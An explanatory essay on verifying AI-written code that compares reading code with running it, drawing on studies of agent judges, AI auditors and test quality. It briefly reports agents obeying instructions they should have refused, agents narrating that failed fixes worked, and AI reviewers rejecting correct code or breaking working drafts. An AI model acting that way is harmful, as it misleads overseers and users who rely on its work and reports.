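Almost all weak catches are false alarms. Some tests fail because a web server is down, and others because they check an internal detail that the engineer was free to change. Meta filters weak catches using rules that recognise such patterns and a group of language models. Each model reads the test, the record of its failure, the code change and the inferred purpose, then estimates how likely it is that the failure reveals a bug.

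Discarding the lowest-rated cases reduced human review by about 70%, and Becker and colleagues believe this lost no real bugs. The models were right more than 98% of the time when they gave a test the lowest rating, but the researchers acknowledge that a filter rejecting everything would also have scored well because there were so few real bugs.

Over about six weeks, the team contacted 41 engineers about the remaining candidates. The message described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether that was expected, without asking the engineers to study a test. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most, so Meta could tolerate a success rate of about one in five.

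All 41 cases rested on a test that had failed, yet most did not lead to a confirmed bug. This counts against treating observation as sufficient. A failing test can show that the program now behaves differently, but someone who knows the purpose of the change has to decide whether the difference is a mistake.

### The first agent judge and its successors

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" in 2024. They had three coding agents attempt 55 small AI-development projects with 365 requirements in total, and built another agent to decide which requirements each project met. That agent did not run the projects, although *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) describes the work as focused on "checking program execution and output format".

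The version of the judge that worked best had five parts, which mapped the project, located the files relevant to a requirement, read them, retrieved relevant steps from the record of the coding agent's work, and asked a language model whether the project met the requirement. The record could include output from programs the coding agent had run, so the judge sometimes read about execution, but it did not depend on this. For projects by the coding agent OpenHands, it agreed with a human panel on 90.2% of requirements with the record and 90.4% without it.

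A plain language model without the record agreed with the panel on 60.4%. Zhuge and colleagues traced their judge's advantage by adding its parts one at a time. With only the part that asks the question, agreement was 65.0%. It rose to 76.0% when they added the project map, 82.2% when the judge could also read files, and 90.4% when it could also locate the right ones. This is good evidence that a judge benefits from being able to find and open files, but it doesn't show whether running them helps.

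The human panel also relied mostly on reading the code. One of its three members wrote that there was "no need to run the code", and another reported "just eyeballing the code for correctness". The third required code to execute, but judged it by reading when an earlier unmet requirement prevented it from running. The three then discussed their disagreements and settled on joint verdicts, so the 90% figure measures agreement with people who had seldom seen the programs run.

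Whether this matters depends on the requirement. One project, a system to recognise emotions in recorded speech, required a particular kind of neural network in the file *src/model.py*, which a judge can check by opening the file. The project also required a working web service that accepts an audio file and returns the emotion. A judge who only reads the code for that service can only predict whether it will work.

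Later judges differ in how far they go beyond reading. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey with the same main title as the original paper, lists only search and reading tools for the 2024 system. For a successor, CodeVisionary, it lists code execution and unit tests. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026) can open an agent's finished work, view images and review the steps the agent took, so it still mostly reads. The judges that Shi and colleagues tested, and those in both VeriCUA systems, can examine a live environment.

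Under You and colleagues' broad definition, an agent judge must carry out at least one explicit check and use the result. Looking up a document can count, and so can reassessing a verdict in light of another judge's criticism. They also compared five agent judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over plain language models. But those benchmarks mainly measure agreement with preferences, so the result is weak evidence about the value of inspecting a real system.

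### A transcript of a run is still an artifact

Reading the transcript of an agent's run is static inspection, like reading any other log. But the agent under review shaped this log by choosing which actions to take and often by writing the commentary on them. It may never have displayed the fact the reviewer needs.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to email some slides to a group, and the agent does so. The transcript looks routine, but the group's membership list, which the agent never opened, includes an address outside the company. A judge can discover the leak by querying the list, but not from the transcript alone.

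To measure the difference, Setia and colleagues had the same model judge an agent's work from either the transcript or read-only access to the environment after the work was done. Of 127 harmful episodes, both judges caught 66 and neither caught 18. The environment judge alone caught 33, and the transcript judge alone caught 10. In most of those 10, the harm was that the agent obeyed an instruction it should have refused, and the environment was left unchanged. The environment judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless episodes compared with the transcript judge's 6.

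Judgments of ordinary tasks can go wrong in the same two ways. In one case from *Agent World Model* (2026), an agent mistakenly created a duplicate event and added a session to it. Each command succeeded, so the transcript could have persuaded a judge that the task was complete, but the event the user meant had not changed. In another case, an agent tried to create a routine, but the recorded state did not change. A strict check would have reported a failure, although the transcript showed that the agent had succeeded.

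A judge can examine a result directly even when the result is a file rather than a running program. If the user asked for a workbook, a judge that opens the saved workbook is examining the result itself, while a transcript only describes how the agent produced it. If the transcript leaves something out, a judge with access to the machine can go and look, while a judge without access has to guess or say that it doesn't know.

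## The view that the two methods should be combined

The two judges in Setia and colleagues' study each caught harmful episodes that the other missed. Results like this support a third view, that a reviewer should both read the artifact and probe the system.

How much a second method adds depends on which defects it misses as well as how many. A mediocre tester who catches what a good reader overlooks can add more than an excellent tester who overlooks the same defects as the reader.

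### How recall and false alarms add up

Suppose that 100 patches are defective. Reading catches 70 of them and testing catches 60, so reading misses 30 and testing misses 40. Their joint recall depends on how many patches escape both:

| How the misses fall | Missed by both | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|
| Testing misses everything that reading misses | 30 | 70% |
| The misses are independent | 12 | 88% |
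| Testing catches everything that reading misses | 0 | 100% |

If the misses are independent, testing has the same 40% miss rate on the 30 patches that reading missed as on the rest, so it misses 12 of them.

Setia and colleagues' judges fell between the first two rows. Of the 127 harmful episodes, the environment judge missed 28 and the transcript judge missed 51. Both judges missed 18 episodes, compared with about 11 expected if their misses had been independent.

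Acting on either method's flags also increases false alarms. Suppose there are also 1,000 sound patches, of which reading wrongly flags 100 and testing wrongly flags 50. If these errors are independent, five patches get both flags, so a reviewer who acts on either flag raises 145 false alarms. Precision is then 38%, compared with 41% for reading alone and 55% for testing alone. A reviewer who waits for both flags raises only five false alarms, with 89% precision, but catches just 42 of the 100 defective patches.

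### What makes misses overlap

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Each defect has some chance of escaping method A and some chance of escaping method B. The chance that a randomly chosen defect escapes both is:

(average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if defects that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. The formula also applies when one method is used twice, but the covariance then cannot be negative, because a defect that was hard to find the first time is just as hard the second time. A second pass therefore usually finds less than independence would suggest.

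Littlewood and colleagues applied this to an experiment with railway signalling programs. In the experiment, 27 students looked for 16 planted faults by checking the code, and 36 looked for them by testing. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

On average, a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. If their misses were independent, a checker and a tester together would miss 20.6% of the faults, but the data imply 18.9%. Two checkers would miss 24.4%, and two testers 30.6%. These joint figures are calculated because each student used only one method. On one of the two programs, the covariance between the two methods' misses was slightly positive, but a checker and a tester would still miss fewer faults than two checkers.

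### Experiments with human reviewers

The best-known comparison of reading and testing is an experiment that Victor Basili and Richard Selby published in a journal in 1987. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, an earlier and fuller report, describe 42 students and 32 professional programmers, most of whose work was on software for satellites. Each person used three techniques, each on a different small program:

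- In *code reading*, they wrote down what each small block of code did, combined these notes into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- In *functional testing*, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code.
- In *structural testing*, they chose inputs from the code so that every statement would run, and saw the specification only afterwards.

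Among the professionals, code reading found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults than the two kinds of testing did on average, and it found more faults per hour, even though the programs had no comments to help a reader. In one of the two student groups, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse. In the other, the methods did not differ significantly.

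The techniques also found different kinds of fault. Reading found more interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, for example by passing it the wrong value. Functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. Testers also reported only 70% of the faults that were visible in the output of their own tests.

Other researchers have run similar experiments. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, describe two earlier ones, by Hetzel and Myers, and a later one by Kamsties and Lott. Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, repeated the comparison with 47 students. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran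 it eight times, six of them with code reading. The ranking kept changing:

| Experiment | Participants | Which found more |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Testing |
| Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM developers | No significant difference |
| Basili and Selby, professionals | 32 programmers | Reading |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995, second run | 23 students | No significant difference |
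| Roper and colleagues | 47 students | Broadly similar |
| Juristo and colleagues, runs with reading | 348 students | Testing |

In the last result, the two kinds of testing averaged 79% and 78% and reading averaged 47%, but the scoring favored testing. Juristo and colleagues gave testers credit for any input that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the fault, while readers had to report it. If the testers had noticed only 70% of the faults they exposed, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, their scores would have been about 55%.

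The link between techniques and fault types did not hold up well either. Juristo and colleagues planted the same types of fault in three programs and found that a type easy to detect in one could be hard to detect in another. A team therefore can't count on reading to catch its interface faults and testing to catch its control faults.

The broader claim that the methods complement each other has more support. Roper and colleagues found the techniques "consistently much more effective when used in combination". Runeson and Andrews found that testing detected more defects, while inspection traced a larger share of them to their source, and that the two found different defects. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues compared 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006). They called the results somewhat inconclusive but thought the methods might be complementary.

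### Choosing among an agent's patches

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on AI verifiers in *R2E-Gym*. Their coding agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the issues. They trained one model to write tests for the candidate patches and another to read each attempt and estimate whether it had succeeded.

The tests often failed to distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others had bugs themselves and failed even the correct fix. A few were *toxic*, meaning that they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones, though for some issues these made up as much as 10% of the tests.

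The reading model could give every attempt a different score, but it seemed to rely partly on the coding agent's commentary. On one failed attempt, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the final patch, the share of issues for which it picked a correct patch fell from 42.8% to 37.6%.

They take this drop as a sign of bias, but a full record also contains legitimate evidence, such as the output of programs the agent ran. Removing only the agent's commentary lowered the result to 41.4%, so most of the record's benefit came from something other than the commentary.

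The hybrid verifier first uses the reading model's scores to discard the weaker candidates. It then runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that pass the most. Finally, it ranks those patches by this sum:

number of generated tests passed + reading model's score

The reading model's score lies between 0 and 1, so in practice it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. A patch that passes eight tests and scores 0.9 ranks above one that passes eight and scores 0.6, and both rank above one that passes seven and scores 0.95.

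Selecting patches with tests alone yielded a correct patch for 43.7% of the issues, compared with 42.8% for reading alone and 51.0% for the hybrid. The hybrid's rate fell to 47.4% without the generated tests. It fell to 49.8% without the first round of discarding, probably because more bad patches then remained that could be ranked too highly because of toxic tests.

Writing more tests was also a better use of computing power than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

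Later systems have kept this design. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar procedure picked a correct patch for 59.3% of the issues, choosing from 16 attempts at each by DeepSWE-Preview, a more recent coding agent. Execution-free readers such as SWE-RM have also improved. Shum and colleagues reported selection results for SWE-RM using reading alone, so we can't tell from their results how much tests would add to a reader that good.

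Combining the methods has taken a lot of computation. For each issue, DeepSWE-Preview used about 850,000 tokens to produce its 16 attempts, and the hybrid used over a million more to choose among them. Reading accounted for about four-fifths of the tokens used for choosing, a figure that excludes the computing time for running the tests.

Han and colleagues replaced the first round of reading with a filter. As a coding model works, it computes lists of numbers that represent the text at each step. The filter compares these with lists saved from earlier successes and failures, adds a score from a small trained model, and keeps the more promising half of the attempts. This cut the tokens used for choosing by 62%, and the share of issues with a correct pick rose slightly, to 60.1%. The gain is about four issues out of 500, so it is safer to conclude that the filter did no harm. With another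 coding agent, one of the ordinary reading models did better than the filter, at 49.7% against 47.7%.

### Scanning websites written by AI

In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) studied overlap between methods of security review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. Andročec examined all 12 with static scanners, which search the source code for risky patterns, and dynamic scanners, which send requests to the running program. He also tested each by hand.

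After merging duplicates, he had 85 findings and judged 75 to be real. Static scans alone found 28, dynamic scans alone found 24 and manual tests alone found 11. Only 12 came from more than one method. Static scans found the most overall, 38 of the 75, so relying on them alone would have missed about half.

The overlap is small partly because the tools look for different things. A static scanner can find a password in the source code, and a dynamic scanner can detect that a server's replies lack a protective header. Andročec also rated 46 of the 75 findings as low severity, and he counted a missing header the same as a flaw that exposes user accounts.

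The most severe automated alert came from a dynamic scanner, which reported that an attacker could hide database commands in ordinary input. Andročec showed in two ways that the alert was false. A tool built for that kind of attack failed to get in, and the source code kept user input separate from the program's database commands.

The most severe real flaw was in a task management application that signed its login tokens with a secret written into the source code. Anyone who knew the secret could forge a token and take over any account. No scanner reported that an attacker could do this, and confirming it took a manual test. Manual tests are slow and cover only the attacks the tester thinks of.

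This is a small study, with one person judging all the findings and one version of each program per prompt. The 75 findings also leave out anything that all the methods missed, so each method's true recall is probably lower than its share of the 75.

### Cost and disagreement

Critics of combining can point out that two methods should beat one because they involve more work. The fair comparison is with spending the same effort on a single method. Suppose that reading misses 10% of defects, testing misses 50%, and all misses are independent. Reading once and testing once leaves 5% of the defects, while reading twice leaves 1%. Littlewood and colleagues accept that using the better method twice can leave fewer defects than using each method once, even when the two methods have different blind spots. Their proof that mixing is best covers only the case where the methods are equally effective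 for the effort spent.

The 1% figure is correct only if the second reading's mistakes are independent of the first's. A language model that reads the same patch twice may well repeat its mistakes, and then the second reading adds little. A different reader might help more. Juristo and colleagues concluded that two people using the same testing technique did better than one person using two techniques.

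Anyone combining the methods also has to decide what to do when they disagree. If a reader reports a bug but the tests pass, the tests may never have run the faulty line. If a test fails but the reader sees nothing wrong, the reader may have missed something or the failure may be a false alarm, as most were at Meta. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fixed rule that usually favors the test results. That is reasonable for picking the best of 26 patches, but a maintainer with only one patch needs to know which method is wrong.

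Often the best way to check a suspected bug is to have the reader name an input that should trigger it, and then run the code on that input. In the Django case, a reader who suspected the local `format` function could have called the patched method with a single date. This takes less work than applying both methods to everything. An auditor of research can likewise read every paper and rerun only the doubtful results. But nobody tests for problems the reader didn't suspect. With the numbers from the first example, this procedure could remove most of the 100 false alarms from reading, but it would catch at most 70 of the 100 defective patches, compared with 88 when both methods examine every patch independently.

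## How many defects AI readers catch and how many they invent

The worked examples above assumed a reader that catches 70 of 100 defective patches and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones. Researchers usually measure real readers against the results of tests the readers never see, so no model's opinion affects which programs count as defective.

### Eight readings of each program

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used 540 short Python problems from two public collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A typical problem has about 40 words of description and a six-line solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, went through the set twice, writing a solution to each problem from its description and some visible tests. Of the resulting 1,080 programs, Dong discarded the 60 that failed the visible tests. Dong counted the 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden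 ones as defective, and the 910 that passed both as correct.

The auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company than the writer. It read the description, the visible tests and the program, and graded each of its findings as blocking or advisory. A program counted as flagged if it had at least one blocking finding. The auditor read all 110 defective programs and a random sample of 150 correct ones, each eight separate times.

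A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Together, the eight readings caught 30.0%, or 33 programs, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 41%. They also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs, while the published figures imply about 4.5% for a single reading. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so further readings would probably have caught more, but false alarms rose at roughly the same pace.

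The 30% recall is lower than some results in earlier sections, but it covers only harder defects. The visible tests had already removed the programs with more obvious faults, so the figure isn't the share of all bugs that the auditor would catch. When Dong planted bugs in correct programs, the same auditor flagged 90 of the 92 altered programs and 11 of the 92 originals. The comparison is loose because the planted bugs were in different problems, but the gap in recall is large.

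### Changing the instructions or the auditor

Dong then added one rule to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover. Over eight readings, recall doubled to 60.9%, and the false-positive rate more than doubled, to 36.7%.

The extra flags did not clearly lead to better code. In a smaller trial, the auditor read 56 defective programs once each and flagged 25 with the rule, compared with 10 without it. After the writer revised its programs once, the share of all programs, defective and correct, that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the rule, but this difference could be due to chance.

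Changing the auditor had a large effect too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the writer's own company, caught only 4 of the 110 defective programs and flagged 5 of the 150 correct ones. But the result depends on what counts as a flag. When Dong also counted advisory findings, Sonnet caught 59.1% of the defective programs and flagged 34.0% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught 34.5% and flagged 19.3%. Sonnet raised concerns about more programs but seldom graded them as blocking. It also ran at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, so asking it eight times could add little. The experiment therefore can't show which model is the better auditor.

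### What share of the flags would be right

Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 were defective. If the auditor had read each program eight times, it would have correctly flagged 33 and wrongly flagged 16% of the 910 programs without defects, or about 146. Of those 179 flags, 33, or 18%, would have been right. A reviewer who picked programs at random would have been right 11% of the time.

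The same calculation gives these results for the other set-ups, counting only blocking findings:

| Auditor | Readings | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with the added rule | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12% |
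| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 27% |
| Three models pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% |

In every row, most of the flags are wrong. The added rule catches 34 more defective programs but also produces about 188 more false alarms.

These figures would change a lot if the auditor had to reproduce each flag before anyone acted on it. Dong repeated the eight readings of the 150 correct programs, this time keeping the text of the findings, and the auditor flagged 20. Another model extracted the inputs mentioned in the findings, and Dong ran each flagged program and the benchmark's solution on them. Two of the 20 programs gave a different answer from the benchmark's solution, nine gave the same answers, and the other nine had no valid input to try. If only those two flags were kept, the 146 false alarms would fall to about 12.

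Some correct flags would also disappear, because an auditor can flag a defective program for the wrong reason. In one reading whose text Dong kept, the auditor flagged nine defective programs but named the actual failure in only five to seven. At that rate, 18 to 26 of the 33 correct flags would remain. Roughly 60% to 70% of the confirmed findings would then be right, up from 18%, while recall would fall from 30% to around 20%.

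This is a rough estimate from very small counts. It also assumes the auditor has a correct solution to compare against, which a reviewer of new code lacks. The two surviving "false alarms" might be real bugs that the hidden tests missed.

### Defects that the specification never settled

Some programs fail hidden tests because whoever wrote them had to guess what the tests required. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of MBPP problem 294, which asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and the letter "b", the function returns 7.5 instead of 3, and someone who has only the description has no reason to call that wrong.

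Many of the defects that Dong's auditors missed seem to involve answers that the program's description did not determine. Across 20 readings, the first three model families never flagged 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models then judged whether each description determined the answer that the hidden tests expected, and they agreed that it did not for 44 of the 57. They found only two programs where the description did determine the answer and the visible tests had not tried the relevant input.

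Those judgements are not very reliable. An earlier classification of the same programs attributed 46 of the 57 to inputs that the visible tests didn't cover. One of the two raters was Claude, which also designed and ran the study under Dong's direction, and the other was one of the auditors whose misses were being judged. A third model, answering a slightly different question, called 38 of the 57 undetermined, but it gave conflicting answers on four of the 11 cases it saw twice.

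Richter and Papadakis provide some outside support, having separately identified 12 MBPP problems by hand as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these are among the problems behind Dong's defective programs, and Dong's raters had labelled nine of the 11 as undetermined.

Dong also tried repairing the descriptions. For 32 of the missed programs, a model saw the inputs that caused the failure, but not the expected answers, and added one rule to the description. With the new descriptions, the auditor correctly identified the failure in nine of the 32 programs. It identified none with the original descriptions or when Dong added a filler sentence of the same length instead. The nine programs came from only five problems, so this is weak statistical evidence. In 23 of the 32 cases, the added rule contradicted the hidden tests, so even a model that had seen the disputed inputs usually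 guessed differently from the people who wrote the benchmark.

Asking a model again often doesn't reveal that a task description is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis found that in more than 10% of MBPP tasks, models repeatedly chose the same wrong interpretation and gave no sign that there was another. A reviewing model may well choose the same wrong interpretation as the model that wrote the code, and so miss the defect.

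AI readers can still flag a defective program when its description is unclear. Both raters had called 68 of the defective programs undetermined, and across six model families and 40 readings, 43 of these were flagged at least once. But a model can flag such a program without identifying the behavior that fails the hidden tests.

### Rejecting correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) looked more closely at false alarms. They used over 700 problems, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each program met its description. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With a second, they also had to explain their answer, and with a third, they had to give an explanation and a fix whenever they answered no.

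Asking for both an explanation and a fix made all five models reject more correct programs on all three of the benchmarks. These are the shares of correct HumanEval and MBPP programs that three of the models rejected:

| Model and benchmark | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
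| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

The longer prompts caught a few more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it answered only yes or no, and almost none with the longest prompt. But it rejected 451 correct programs with the longest prompt, up from 184 with the yes-or-no prompt.

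Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these wrong rejections. In 48%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Ugare and Chandra's form cut false alarms by making the agent lay out its evidence, but asking Jin and Chen's models for an explanation made their verdicts worse. Much of the difference may arise because Ugare and Chandra's agent had to trace the code before it reached a conclusion, while Jin and Chen's models gave their verdict before justifying it.

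*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether accuracy depends on whether a model gives its reason or its verdict first, using 114 pairs of correct and buggy circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. For three models with high false-alarm rates, putting the reason first raised accuracy by eight points on average. Telling them to trace the design step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote did not help, because the model usually repeated its mistakes.

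Together, the 12 models that Mahmud tested made 325 wrong rejections and missed 59 bugs. Results varied widely between models, and the most accurate ones rejected only about 2% of the correct designs, so overcorrection is avoidable, at least for short designs with clear specifications. The models that Jin and Chen tested are all at least a year old, and their rejection rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

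Models sometimes miss more defects than they invent. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports 1,069 misses and 148 false alarms by 14 models that checked programs for fixed properties such as memory safety. These totals also depend on how many faulty and sound programs the models saw. In 44% of the misses, the model did not consider the input or path that triggers the fault. Faulty reasoning caused 49% of the false alarms.

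Giving a reviewer more material to reason from can have the same effect as a longer prompt. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 coding agent to fix software issues. When reviewers were given structured evidence that nobody had checked, they caught more defects but also rejected more correct patches.

Running the code helped much more. When a model rejected a program, Jin and Chen ran both the program and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and some generated ones. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something. Averaged over the five models, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose slightly. A reviewer with only generated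 tests would probably do worse, because the benchmark's tests already encode the right answers.

### When the reviewer rewrites the code

A false alarm costs more when the reviewer can act on it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running them, and submitted a final program. Hidden tests scored the drafts and the final programs:

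| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |

The base rate again explains part of this pattern. Only 10 of Claude's drafts were wrong, so a reviewer had few drafts to fix and many correct ones it could break. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six and broken about eight, for a small net loss. It actually fixed fewer and broke more. In one case it replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed.

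The set-up encouraged this kind of rewriting because the reviewer always had to submit a complete program and the prompt told it to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything. Some of the fixes were also minor. In at least one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading an answer.

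The pass rate alone would not have shown most of this. When Claude reviewed its own work, the review changed the outcome on six problems, but the pass rate stayed the same.

### Recall without a false-positive rate

A reviewer can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without the false positive rate. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of the buggy designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. If one design in ten were defective, about 16% of GPT-4.1's flags would be right, compared with 86% of Haiku's.

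Many studies of code review cannot show how many defects AI reviewers invent. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The agents could run code but mostly read it. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older.

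That is a large improvement on realistic work. But every change in the test contained a known bug, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would object to a sound change. The agent wrote about six comments per change, and the scoring checked only whether any of them described the known bug. Some of the other comments may point to real bugs that nobody has recorded, and some may be false alarms that would take a developer time to rule out.

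## Whether passing the tests settles that code is correct

In most of the accuracy figures so far, a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. People who trust execution more than reading tend to accept this standard, since a passing test records something that really happened. But a test is also an artifact, and the person or model that wrote it may have got the inputs or the expected result wrong.

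Bad tests distort reviewers' scores as well as those of coding agents. Suppose 100 patches pass the tests but 11 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would flag those 11, and a researcher who relied on the tests would count them as false alarms.

### The oracle problem

In Python, `round(2.5)` returns 2, although many people learned at school to round it up to 3. Python deliberately rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2 is the intended result, but it would be wrong for a shop that has to round halves up on its invoices. A tester can't find out which rule the shop needs by running the function again.

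Running a program shows what it did, but only a specification can establish whether that was right. This is called the *oracle problem*. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how 33 studies of patches used tests as evidence. They call a patch *plausible* if it passes a particular set of tests, which is a much weaker claim than saying it does what it should in every situation it will meet. They point out that more test runs cover more behaviour but do not verify the expected results.

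A developer or a model can work out those expected results from a description of the task, but small models are bad at this. *Nexus* (2025) examined faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for problems from seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, about 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output rather than the input.

When AI tools instead take the expected results from the existing code, they can write tests that treat its bugs as correct behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often this happens by planting faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse.

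In ordinary use, the second figure would be zero, because such tools discard any test that keeps failing on the code being tested. The study counted some bug-revealing tests only because the researchers kept the failures. A test that passes because of a bug also fails once somebody fixes the bug, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

The software that runs the tests can also be faulty. Wu and colleagues describe an older audit of automatic repair by Qi and colleagues, in which one of the programs being repaired was the interpreter for the PHP language. The patched interpreter also helped run the tests, so a bad patch could affect its own test results.

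### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified takes its hidden tests from the change that originally fixed each issue. Some fail before the fix and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. The projects' developers wrote them with one fix in mind and had no reason to guard against every wrong fix an AI agent might later submit.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark ran only the test files that the original developers had changed. They ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three coding agents and found that 68 (7.8%) were wrong.

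They then had a model look for tests on which an agent's patch and the official fix behaved differently, and it found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue was too vague. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

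A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), put the share higher. It collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents of the time. For each fix, models wrote tests for nearby code that the existing tests never ran. They also wrote wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch those patches. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

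One example involves a Django command that opens a PostgreSQL database. Django passes the database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first, but the original tests only used a password that was already text. As a result, 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail for anyone whose settings gave the password as a number.

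Those patches are wrong if Django should accept a numeric password, but the original tests don't settle whether it should. Wu and colleagues warn that stronger tests can reject valid alternatives along with real errors. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having models find and loosen tests that depended on details of the official fix. Their 19.8% figure still relies on models' judgement of what counts as a detail.

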